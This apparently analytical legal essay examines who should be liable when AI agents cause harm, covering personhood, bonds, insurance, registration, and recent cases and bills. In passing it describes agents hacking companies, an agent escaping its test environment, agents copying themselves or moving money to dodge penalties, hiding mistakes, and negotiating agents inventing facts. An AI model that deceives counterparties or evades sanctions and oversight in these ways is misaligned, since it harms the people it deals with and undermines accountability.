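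The agent's managers would also be unlikely to buy insurance for the rest. If someone with $30,000 insures himself against a liability of $100,000, 70% of his premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. Shavell concluded that such people may reasonably decide not to insure, even if they dislike risk.

### Electronic personality

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a new legal status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" (quoted in List). Supporters said this would let people insure robots individually and make robots liable for damage, as companies are. Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines.

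Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, in *Of, For, and By the People*, called such a law "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". They reviewed earlier cases of the law treating things as persons, and found that some had led to abuse or incoherence. They concluded that any moral interests the new status might protect were highly uncertain, and that the difficulty of holding electronic persons accountable outweighed them. The fund example supports their worry about accountability. An electronic person with $30 million can be fully liable for a $100 million loss and still leave most of the victims unpaid and its developer with no reason to test.

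List replies that making an AI system a legal person would not absolve its makers, just as making a company a legal person does not absolve its directors. This is true of directors who do something wrong themselves, but company law also limits what shareholders can lose, usually to the money they invested. A developer resembles a director when it designs an agent and a shareholder when it funds one. It could still owe damages for careless testing if lawmakers treated it like a director, but it could lose only the fund if they treated it like a shareholder.

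Electronic personality weakens developers' incentives for safety if the agent's liability replaces the developer's, but not if it adds to the developer's. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) describes a similar disagreement among scholars and policymakers. Some think that limited legal standing for AI would deter negligent design and deployment, while others fear that it would shield people from accountability, as corporate personhood sometimes has. Legal standing would have this deterrent effect only if the agent's liability cost the developer money it would not otherwise have lost.

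List's criterion for giving AI systems legal rights is whether doing so promotes the interests of those who matter for their own sake, especially human beings. In 2021 he suspected that giving them rights did not yet do this. A form of legal personality that made it cheaper for developers to skip safety testing would fail his criterion unless it had some larger benefit, such as allowing useful contracts that would otherwise be impossible.

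### Making people pay for what the agent can't

Lawmakers could make an agent liable without releasing its developer from liability. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, points out that the law already deals with harms for which several parties are liable. Under the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of non-binding guidelines, a victim who suffers one indivisible harm from several parties can claim the full amount from any of them, but can't recover more than he lost. If this rule applied to the agent and its developer, the suppliers could take $30 million from the fund and $70 million from the developer.

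Under the same guidelines, each party owes only its own part if there is a reasonable basis for dividing the harm, so the developer could still avoid paying for much of it. Suppose a court attributed $90 million of the loss to the agent and $10 million to the developer. The fund would pay $30 million and the developer $10 million, so the suppliers would lose $60 million. The developer could lose only $40 million, including the fund, and would skip the testing. The more of the harm a court attributed to the agent, the less the developer could lose. Holding the agent accountable is therefore much safer if the developer must cover whatever the agent cannot pay.

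Waltermann shows that lawmakers can hold an agent liable without excusing anyone else, but they may not do so, and developers would have good reason to lobby for rules that limit their own liability. Joint liability also applies only to parties that are already liable. If a developer owes damages only when it was negligent, the suppliers must first show that its testing was inadequate, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files.

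List offers two ways around this difficulty. His licensing proposal would require either the system or its legal representatives to take responsibility. For systems that cannot realistically bear responsibility, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm the system does, even if nobody was at fault.

These arrangements differ in how well they protect the developer's incentive to test. An agent that can make good moral judgments may do less harm, but if it pays only from its fund, its developer can still lose no more than $30 million. Transferring responsibility to a legal representative protects the incentive better if the representative has enough money. If the representative is a company that the developer set up with $30 million, the developer's possible loss is still limited to that amount.

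A referee of List's paper suggested another arrangement, based on employers' liability for their employees. A court would decide whether the agent had acted unreasonably while pursuing its deployer's purposes, and if so, the deployer would pay. The agent would not need to understand moral reasons. This could appeal to people on both sides of the debate about AI accountability, because the court would judge the agent's conduct but a company would pay the damages.

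Strict liability for owners, like the referee's arrangement, puts the cost on the deployer, which may not be the company that developed the agent. A deployer that expects to pay has a reason to confirm new account numbers by phone. Whether the developer also tests more depends on whether the deployer can tell a well-tested agent from a badly tested one. Shavell argues that a party liable for someone else's accidents will insist on care in their contract if it can observe how careful the other is. If it can't, its liability doesn't directly make the other more careful. A large bank might be able to demand a developer's test results, but a small firm that rents the invoice agent for a monthly fee probably could not.

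### Bonds and insurance

Regulators could also require a bond, which is money that a company sets aside in advance and loses if it causes harm. In the example, a $60 million bond would be enough to make testing worthwhile, since the developer would expect to lose $5.2 million with testing and $6 million without it. But the bond would leave the suppliers $40 million short. A regulator who wants victims to recover everything therefore needs a larger bond than one who only wants to make the developer careful.

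The bond must also increase as use of the agent grows. All copies of an agent share its weaknesses, so one fault can cause losses at thousands of companies in the same week. If the regulator sets the bond when the agent has ten customers and never raises it, the developer's possible loss stays the same while the harm the agent could cause keeps growing. Once a large claim has emptied the bond, the developer loses nothing more if the agent causes further harm. The regulator should therefore suspend the agent until the developer has paid in more money.

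Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that requiring companies or people to hold a minimum amount of assets shuts out some who would do more good than harm but don't have the money. He found that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm someone could cause. If a regulator sets the requirement slightly below that harm, the people it newly admits have almost the right incentives, because they can lose nearly as much as the harm they could cause. A few may take part when they shouldn't, but they do very little damage compared with the good the others do.

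Insurance can solve this problem for small developers. Suppose a start-up with $10 million makes a useful payment agent that could cause the same $100 million loss. It cannot afford a $60 million bond, and without insurance it would skip the testing, because it can lose only $10 million. Suppose the law then requires it to insure the full loss, and the insurer can check whether it has done the testing. The insurer would charge about $2 million if it has and $10 million if it hasn't. The start-up therefore does the testing and buys the cheaper policy for a total of $6 million, which it can afford, and the victims are fully covered.

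If the insurer can't check whether a developer tested its agent, compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to test. The premium is the same either way and the insurer pays for any harm, so the developer saves $4 million by skipping the testing. An insurer that expects this will charge every developer the higher premium for an untested agent. A large developer that would have tested its agent if it faced the loss itself may stop once it is fully insured. Shavell also found that paying the premium gives someone who could lose everything he owns less reason to be careful. If he has $200,000 and pays a $30,000 premium, he has only $170,000 left to lose.

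An insurer could limit this damage by making the developer pay the first part of any claim. If the developer had to pay the first $60 million, testing would still be worthwhile. But only a developer with that much money could buy such a policy, so small companies would again have a problem. Shavell concluded that when insurers cannot observe care, requiring a minimum amount of assets may be better than requiring insurance.

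How well insurance would work for AI agents therefore depends on what insurers can verify. Shavell thought insurers could verify safety devices more easily than behaviour. By analogy, an insurer could easily confirm that a payment agent cannot change account numbers without a phone call to the supplier, but would have more difficulty judging whether a developer had tested the agent on enough kinds of forgery. Insurers might then offer discounts for safeguards they can check and ignore others that matter more.

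Bonds and compulsory insurance are most useful when the victims are not the developer's customers. Shavell notes that customers who know about a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which already gives the company a reason to make its products safer. The companies that buy the invoice agent can look for a better one if it loses them money. Their suppliers did not choose the agent and may not know it exists, so their losses affect the developer only if it has to pay for them.

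For harms too large for any bond or insurance policy to cover, Shavell considers safety regulation and criminal penalties. A regulator could require the $4 million of testing, and the developer would have to do it however little it stood to lose. But the regulator must know which precautions to require, which is difficult for a technology that changes every few months. Safety rules also don't make a company pay for the harm that remains after it has followed them, so it may still sell agents whose risks outweigh their benefits. The threat of prison could make managers more careful when their company has little to lose, although prisons are expensive. Because each remedy has faults, Shavell thinks a combination would work best.

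### Agents without an owner

A bond or an insurance policy is useful only if someone can connect the agent to it. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes injurers who can't pay from injurers whom nobody catches, which earlier writers had often treated as the same problem. Both problems reduce what an injurer expects to lose, but they need different remedies. Suppose a rich developer has only a 40% chance of being identified after its agent causes a loss of $100 million. It expects to lose only $40 million, so it has less reason to test the agent. A court could correct this by awarding $250 million whenever it identifies the developer, which would raise the expected loss to $100 million. If the developer had only $30 million, a higher award would make no difference because the developer couldn't pay it.

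Registration is the most direct way to make a developer or deployer easier to find. A register of agents and operators might have identified the person behind the OpenClaw agent in minutes.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that holding an owner responsible will sometimes be impossible because no owner can be found. They work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI agents. For example, an agent might earn enough money to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, the victim would have nobody to sue. An owner might also hide behind anonymous companies, or a loose network of programmers might have built the agent together.

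Leibo and colleagues compare such an agent to a ship. A shipowner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so maritime law allows a court to seize the ship itself and sell it to pay for damage it caused, even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. The researchers propose treating some AI agents similarly, so that a court could take an agent's money or stop its software from running. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent could be open to sanctions without having a right to vote. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* reports that the legal scholar Nadia Batenka also sees legal personhood for AI as a bundle rather than all or nothing.

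The case for making an agent liable is strongest when its owner has died, because a victim who has nobody else to sue loses nothing by it. Seizing the agent's money compensates the victim, and stopping the agent prevents it from doing more harm. But neither can influence the decisions of an owner who is already dead. A rule meant to make him more careful has to apply when he releases the agent, for example by requiring a bond before the agent may operate.

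A special rule for ownerless agents could also encourage owners to hide their ownership. If the owner of an agent can lose $100 million but an ownerless agent can lose only its own $30 million, anyone who runs a risky agent has a reason to conceal their connection to it. Courts should therefore look for an owner first, and regulators should require at least as large a bond for an ownerless agent as for an owned one.

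For AI agents that have an owner, Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", which is registered capital or insurance to cover the damage an agent may do. In ancient Rome, a *peculium* was a fund that a slave owner could give a slave to do business with, and the owner was liable only up to its value. If the digital version covers all the damage, the victims lose nothing. But if it covers $30 million of a possible $100 million and the owner owes no more than that, it recreates the judgment-proof problem. Rome's limit made it safer for owners to let slaves trade, and a limit for AI would likewise encourage companies to use agents, including ones they should have tested more.

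Registration also has to prevent agents from starting again under a new name. A person can't easily change his face or fingerprints, but an agent can copy itself and obtain new credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this with the dishonest practice of closing a company that owes money and opening a nearly identical one. Their proposals include:

- recording which agent or person created each new agent
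- linking agents to the verified identity of a human operator, if there is one
- requiring a deposit that the agent loses if it breaks the rules
- putting any new agent on probation if its operator has faced sanctions before

Under the registration proposal, the companies that run large language models would do much of the enforcement by refusing to serve unregistered agents. Training such models is expensive, so only a few companies do it, and the authorities can identify them. However, some companies publish their models for anyone to download. Operators who want to avoid liability would choose one of these, because they could run an agent on their own computers without a company's permission. Registration would therefore work best for agents that need banks or large customers, which could refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

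Leibo and colleagues assume that the developers of the underlying models are already adequately accountable, so their proposal can only add to those developers' liability, not replace it. If a fault in a model makes thousands of registered agents pay forged invoices, taking the agents' deposits will not make the model's developer test the next version more carefully unless the developer put up some of that money.

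### Could penalties deter the agent itself?

So far, penalties have worked by costing people money. They might also deter the AI agent itself, as a fine deters a driver. According to Leibo and colleagues, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that AI systems with no property have nothing to lose. If the law let these systems own property and make contracts, Salib and Goldstein argued, the threat of losing that property could deter them. They used game theory to support this.

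The model for developers also fits this argument. Suppose an agent trades on its own account, needs its $2 million to reach its goals, and faces a 1% chance of a penalty that would take all of it. An extra check would cost $10,000 and cut that chance to 0.2%. The check reduces the expected loss from the penalty by $16,000, so an agent that pursues its goals rationally will make it. The intentional stance lets us predict this without assuming that the agent feels fear or regret.

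But the prediction holds only if the agent knows about the penalty, takes it into account when it acts, and has goals that extend beyond its current task. An agent whose only goal is to finish today's invoices loses nothing if a court takes its money next month. The agent must also be unable to avoid the penalty. If it can move its $2 million to a copy of itself before the court acts, it has no reason to pay for the check.

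Some evidence suggests that current language models do not respond to threats in this way. In Ozer and Nti's experiment on cheating, neither threatening shutdown nor warning of an audit made a significant difference. But those models owned nothing and faced short programming tasks, so the experiment did not test Salib and Goldstein's proposal. An agent that manages its own money for months might behave differently.

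Even if penalties can deter an agent, there is usually a simpler way to make it careful. If an agent will weigh the risk of losing $2 million, its developer could probably train it, or its deployer could instruct it, to give the same weight to a supplier's loss, without giving the agent any property. Penalties would add most where nobody can change the agent's goals, as when it has outlived its owner or ignores its instructions, but courts would also find it hardest to enforce penalties against these agents.

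Giving agents property could also lead them to hide their mistakes or delete their records, because an agent with something to lose has a reason to avoid being caught as well as a reason to avoid causing harm. Leibo and colleagues discuss making agents that break the rules into outlaws, so that registered agents would refuse to deal with them. The threat might deter other agents, but one that had already lost its money and registration would have little left to lose, and if nobody shut it down, it might carry on in an illegal market.

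Deterring the agent also conflicts with deterring its developer. A penalty can deter the agent in the way Salib and Goldstein describe only if the agent owns the money and can spend it on its own goals. But the penalty deters the developer only if the developer loses the money too. If the agent earned its $30 million and the developer has no claim on it, a court can take all of it without costing the developer anything. A law that gives agents property to make them careful should therefore require a separate bond from the developer, or make the developer owe whatever the agent can't pay.

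## How the law assigns responsibility for AI agents

If an AI agent owes damages in place of its developer, the developer has less reason to be careful. Courts and legislatures that have considered letting an AI be liable in a company's place have mostly refused. They disagree more about which people and companies should be responsible for what the agent does, and about what to do when a crime requires an intention that nobody had.

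### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page saying that the airline did not accept claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

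In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

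The idea of a separate entity was Rivers's interpretation of Air Canada's argument. The airline gave no reason for its position. Taken literally, that position would also excuse it from liability for what its human staff tell customers.

Rivers held the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not just because it owned the chatbot. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including 651 in damages. His reasoning would apply equally if the chatbot were an agent, because an airline must also take care that its call-centre staff give correct answers.

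The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. The law firm Dickinson Wright still expects American courts to reach the same result (*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026).

The company behind Character.AI made the opposite argument after a 14-year-old who had become attached to one of its chatbots died by suicide. It claimed that the chatbot was a neutral tool that merely responded to users. According to Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent*, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case on this basis. The court considered how the company had designed the chatbot and whether it should have foreseen that users would come to depend on it. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, but its approach suggests that calling an AI a mere tool is no safer a defense than calling it a separate party.

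### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences and present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how far other people or entities were at fault.

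If the supplier in the forged invoice case sued in California, the company could not defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to accept the new account number. It could still argue that the forgery would have fooled any reasonable check, or that the developer hid a known weakness.

AB 316 therefore rules out Sparrow's premise that nobody else can be responsible for what a machine does autonomously. It leaves room for Matthias's argument, which is about what people could predict and control. A developer may still say that no reasonable tester would have foreseen the agent's behaviour. Judges will have to decide whether such a claim is real evidence about foreseeability or just restates the banned defence.

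AB 316 prevents a careless company from using the agent as an excuse, but it does not itself make anyone liable. In a negligence claim, the supplier would still have to prove that someone was careless, so he would lose if everyone had taken proper care.

AB 316's ban on this defence may matter less than it seems if companies rarely use the defence. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws over its agents' hacking, and says the company cannot avoid liability by claiming that "an AI did it". According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI responded by pointing to the technical report it published, its decision to slow development and a model it held back. These arguments concern the company's own conduct, and AB 316 allows them.

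### Denying AI legal personhood

An AI could pay damages itself only if lawmakers gave it some way to own money and answer claims, usually by making it a legal person. Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. All three laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment.

These laws prevent a developer from naming its agent as the legal person who owes the damages, but they do not specify who does. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, HB 469, would go further by making an AI's owner or user responsible for the harm it does, while leaving developers open to product liability claims. It would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors or managers.

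That last provision addresses a loophole. Gervais and Nay point out that the law of several American states lets an AI system run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is a legal person even if no court recognises the AI as one, so a developer could create a judgment-proof defendant by putting $30 million into such a company and letting its agent run it. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to control who can run a company or how much money it must hold, as well as what counts as a person.

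A strict ban might also make it harder for courts to proceed against an agent that has outlived its owner, as Leibo and colleagues propose.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Parliament suggested an electronic personality in 2017, but the EU did not adopt it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive instead treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it will cover products that companies place on the market after that date.

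A victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias thought it unfair to hold manufacturers responsible for what their machines learned. The directive need not contradict him, because it requires manufacturers to pay compensation without finding them blameworthy.

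The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and, if the manufacturer refuses, presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. A manufacturer can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. For AI, the defence could bring back part of the responsibility gap, since developers often cannot find a weakness by inspecting the model.

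The directive would not help the supplier in the invoice case, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient harmed when a hospital's agent changed a prescription would be in a much better position.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims who sue for negligence. Under certain conditions, a court could have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the AI's harmful output unless the defendant showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. The supplier would therefore depend on national law, and might have to show that a particular careless decision led to the payment, using evidence that the company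 and developer hold.

### When no human intended the crime

People can win claims for negligence or defective products without proving that anyone meant to cause harm, but many crimes require intent. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It punishes some people who cause damage recklessly, but only if their access was intentional. This makes the law hard to apply when an agent breaks into a computer and nobody told it to, as in the 2026 incidents.

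The federal appeals court for the western United States has taken the view that an AI agent cannot violate hacking law but the person using it might, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing laws may not make clear whether the companies behind such agents are responsible. Some legal experts expect prosecutors to face an extremely high burden because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to hack (Los Angeles Times, *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, 2026). FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that his agency should pursue people who created such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Under that policy, the FBI would probably not pursue a developer that was merely careless.

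Gervais and Nay think that recklessness can fill part of this gap. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have followed, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A developer who saw an agent escape from its test environment and then ran it again with the same weak controls could be reckless, even if the developer never expected the agent to attack a particular company. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation in the Los Angeles Times to owning a tiger and putting no lock on its cage.

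A developer could not avoid this by refusing to test its agents, because American courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. But neither point is enough to convict if the offence requires intentional access and the developer only took a risk. For such cases, Gervais and Nay suggest new endangerment offences that would punish people for knowingly exposing others to an unjustifiable danger, even if no harm followed.

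Part of the gap would remain, since a developer that took every reasonable precaution would commit no crime under these proposals. That seems right if Danaher is correct that people deserve punishment only for intention, recklessness or gross negligence. The law should close the gap for reckless developers, but closing it completely would mean convicting people who did nothing wrong.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

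On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill to close some of this gap. Despite its headline, MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes main provisions that would not make any agent liable.

The bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. "Operator" probably means a business that runs an agent, such as the company in the invoice case, not only the employee who supervises it. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers who commit,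 attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences.

The words "had reason to know" would cover a developer that never tested its agent although any competent company would have. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley had earlier described a narrower rule, under which prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and do not create reasonable safeguards. Criminal punishment is easier to justify under the narrower rule, because a company that ignores a known danger is more culpable than one that overlooks it.

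The standard for operators is less clear. MeriTalk's summary describes the agent as recklessly causing the damage. If the bill means this literally, a court would have to decide whether the agent consciously disregarded a risk before it could convict the operator, and an operator might avoid conviction by arguing that software cannot be reckless. Hawley's account avoids this problem by making users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". A court would then look at what the operator knew about the agent and allowed it to do.

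The bill concerns hacking, and the company had given its agent access to the bank account, so the bill would probably not cover the forged invoice. A broader proposal from 2025, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims over them, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

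Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Murphy have introduced their bill. It had not become law by 9 November 2026, when Dickinson Wright discussed what would change if it passed. President Donald Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, so the bill's prospects are uncertain. Murphy says it would make the heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly or face prison. Even without the bill, Florida's attorney general is already trying to hold one chief executive personally accountable by suing Sam Altman as well as his company, OpenAI.

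### Contracts that make the customer responsible

Some developers are trying to reduce their liability by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest developers, which it does not name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. These terms move responsibility from one company to another without needing to treat the AI as a separate party.

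There is a case for making customers responsible for what they control. The company in the invoice case, for example, could have required a phone call for each new account number. But if the agent accepted the forgery because of a weakness that only the developer could have found, a customer held "solely" responsible would be responsible for a fault it had no way to correct.

Such a contract binds only the companies that agree to it. The supplier never accepted its terms, so he can still sue the developer, and the contract cannot protect the developer from prosecution. Under the European Union's new directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. American courts may also let outsiders sue the company that supplies an AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring software was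 liable for discrimination because the company itself, rather than its software, acted as the employer's agent.

But a victim will often sue the business he dealt with. If the supplier recovers his $40,000 from the company that paid the wrong account, that company's contract with the developer may prevent it from recovering any of the money. Across thousands of customers, the developer could lose much less than its agent costs other people. A large bank might be able to refuse these terms, but a small firm would probably have to accept them or choose another product. Laws that hold "companies" responsible may therefore give the developer little incentive to prevent such losses unless they also limit how much of the cost it can pass to its customers.

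### Acting with a purpose without being liable

Courts can apply these laws and still recognize that AI agents have goals. Gervais and Nay argue that courts can treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and still hold a person or company liable for it. They write that legal intent has never been simply a report of what happens in someone's mind. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable buyer. American law also lets software form a contract that no human has reviewed, because the decision to use the software for transactions supplies the necessary intent.

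Gervais and Nay separate questions of legal status, attribution and governance. Status concerns whether the invoice agent is a legal person, which they think it should not be. Attribution concerns whose act the payment was and whether it was intentional. A court could find that the agent paid in order to settle the invoice and treat the payment as the company's act. Governance covers practical arrangements such as insurance, which a legislature can settle without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

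Gervais and Nay's evidence that agents behave purposefully comes from two experiments. In the first, they asked an agent to build a web server with a login system and repeatedly broke something it needed, such as a file permission. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times. The agents invented budget limits and other constraints, although nobody had told them to deceive. Gervais and Nay say that Claude Code, an AI programming tool, carried out the experiments and a preliminary evaluation with little human direction, so the results need independent checking. But the results are relevant to negligence even if nobody accepts that the agents had intentions, because a company that knows its negotiating agent tends to make up facts cannot plausibly claim to be surprised when the agent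 misleads a customer.

Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh five factors when deciding whether to treat an AI's conduct as intentional: its autonomy, its persistence towards a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it is used. Autonomy and persistence are good evidence of purpose, but the other factors are mostly reasons for making a company pay. An agent does not act more purposefully because it works in a hospital or because nobody can explain its decisions. If a court calls conduct intentional for these reasons, it may present a decision about who should bear a risk as a finding about what the agent was trying to do.

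Gervais and Nay argue that a finding that an AI acted with intent can apply to one area of law and not another, gives the AI no rights, and leaves responsibility with the person or company it acts for. This is their reply to the objection that an AI whose intentions count in court is already close to being a legal person. They also reject finding the AI itself guilty of crimes, since a court could not meaningfully punish, deter or shame it.

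Comparing AI agents with employees creates a more serious difficulty. An employer is usually liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but not for everything they do for their own purposes. If an AI agent is like an employee, a company could argue that the agent was pursuing its own purposes. Dickinson Wright notes that a leading American summary of agency law rules out this excuse by treating a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Gervais and Nay rely instead on the breadth of the agent's instructions, since a company that tells an agent to get the best available terms gives it wide discretion in how it does so. This argument works well if the agent lies to get a lower price, but less well if it breaks into another company's computers. Courts that describe AI agents as having purposes therefore need a rule like California's to stop companies from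 using those purposes as an excuse.

Aaron Rieke, a former US Federal Trade Commission official, told a panel in October 2026 that, in practice, "the lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that the speakers still saw hard cases, such as a freely available model that several parties have modified, or harm that no person intended.

In the invoice case, the agent's records might show that it knowingly ignored a warning sign to save time. A court could describe this as a deliberate choice without making the agent a defendant. The court could then ask whether the developer had seen the same behaviour in its tests, and why the company's managers allowed an agent that put speed before accuracy to change suppliers' bank details.
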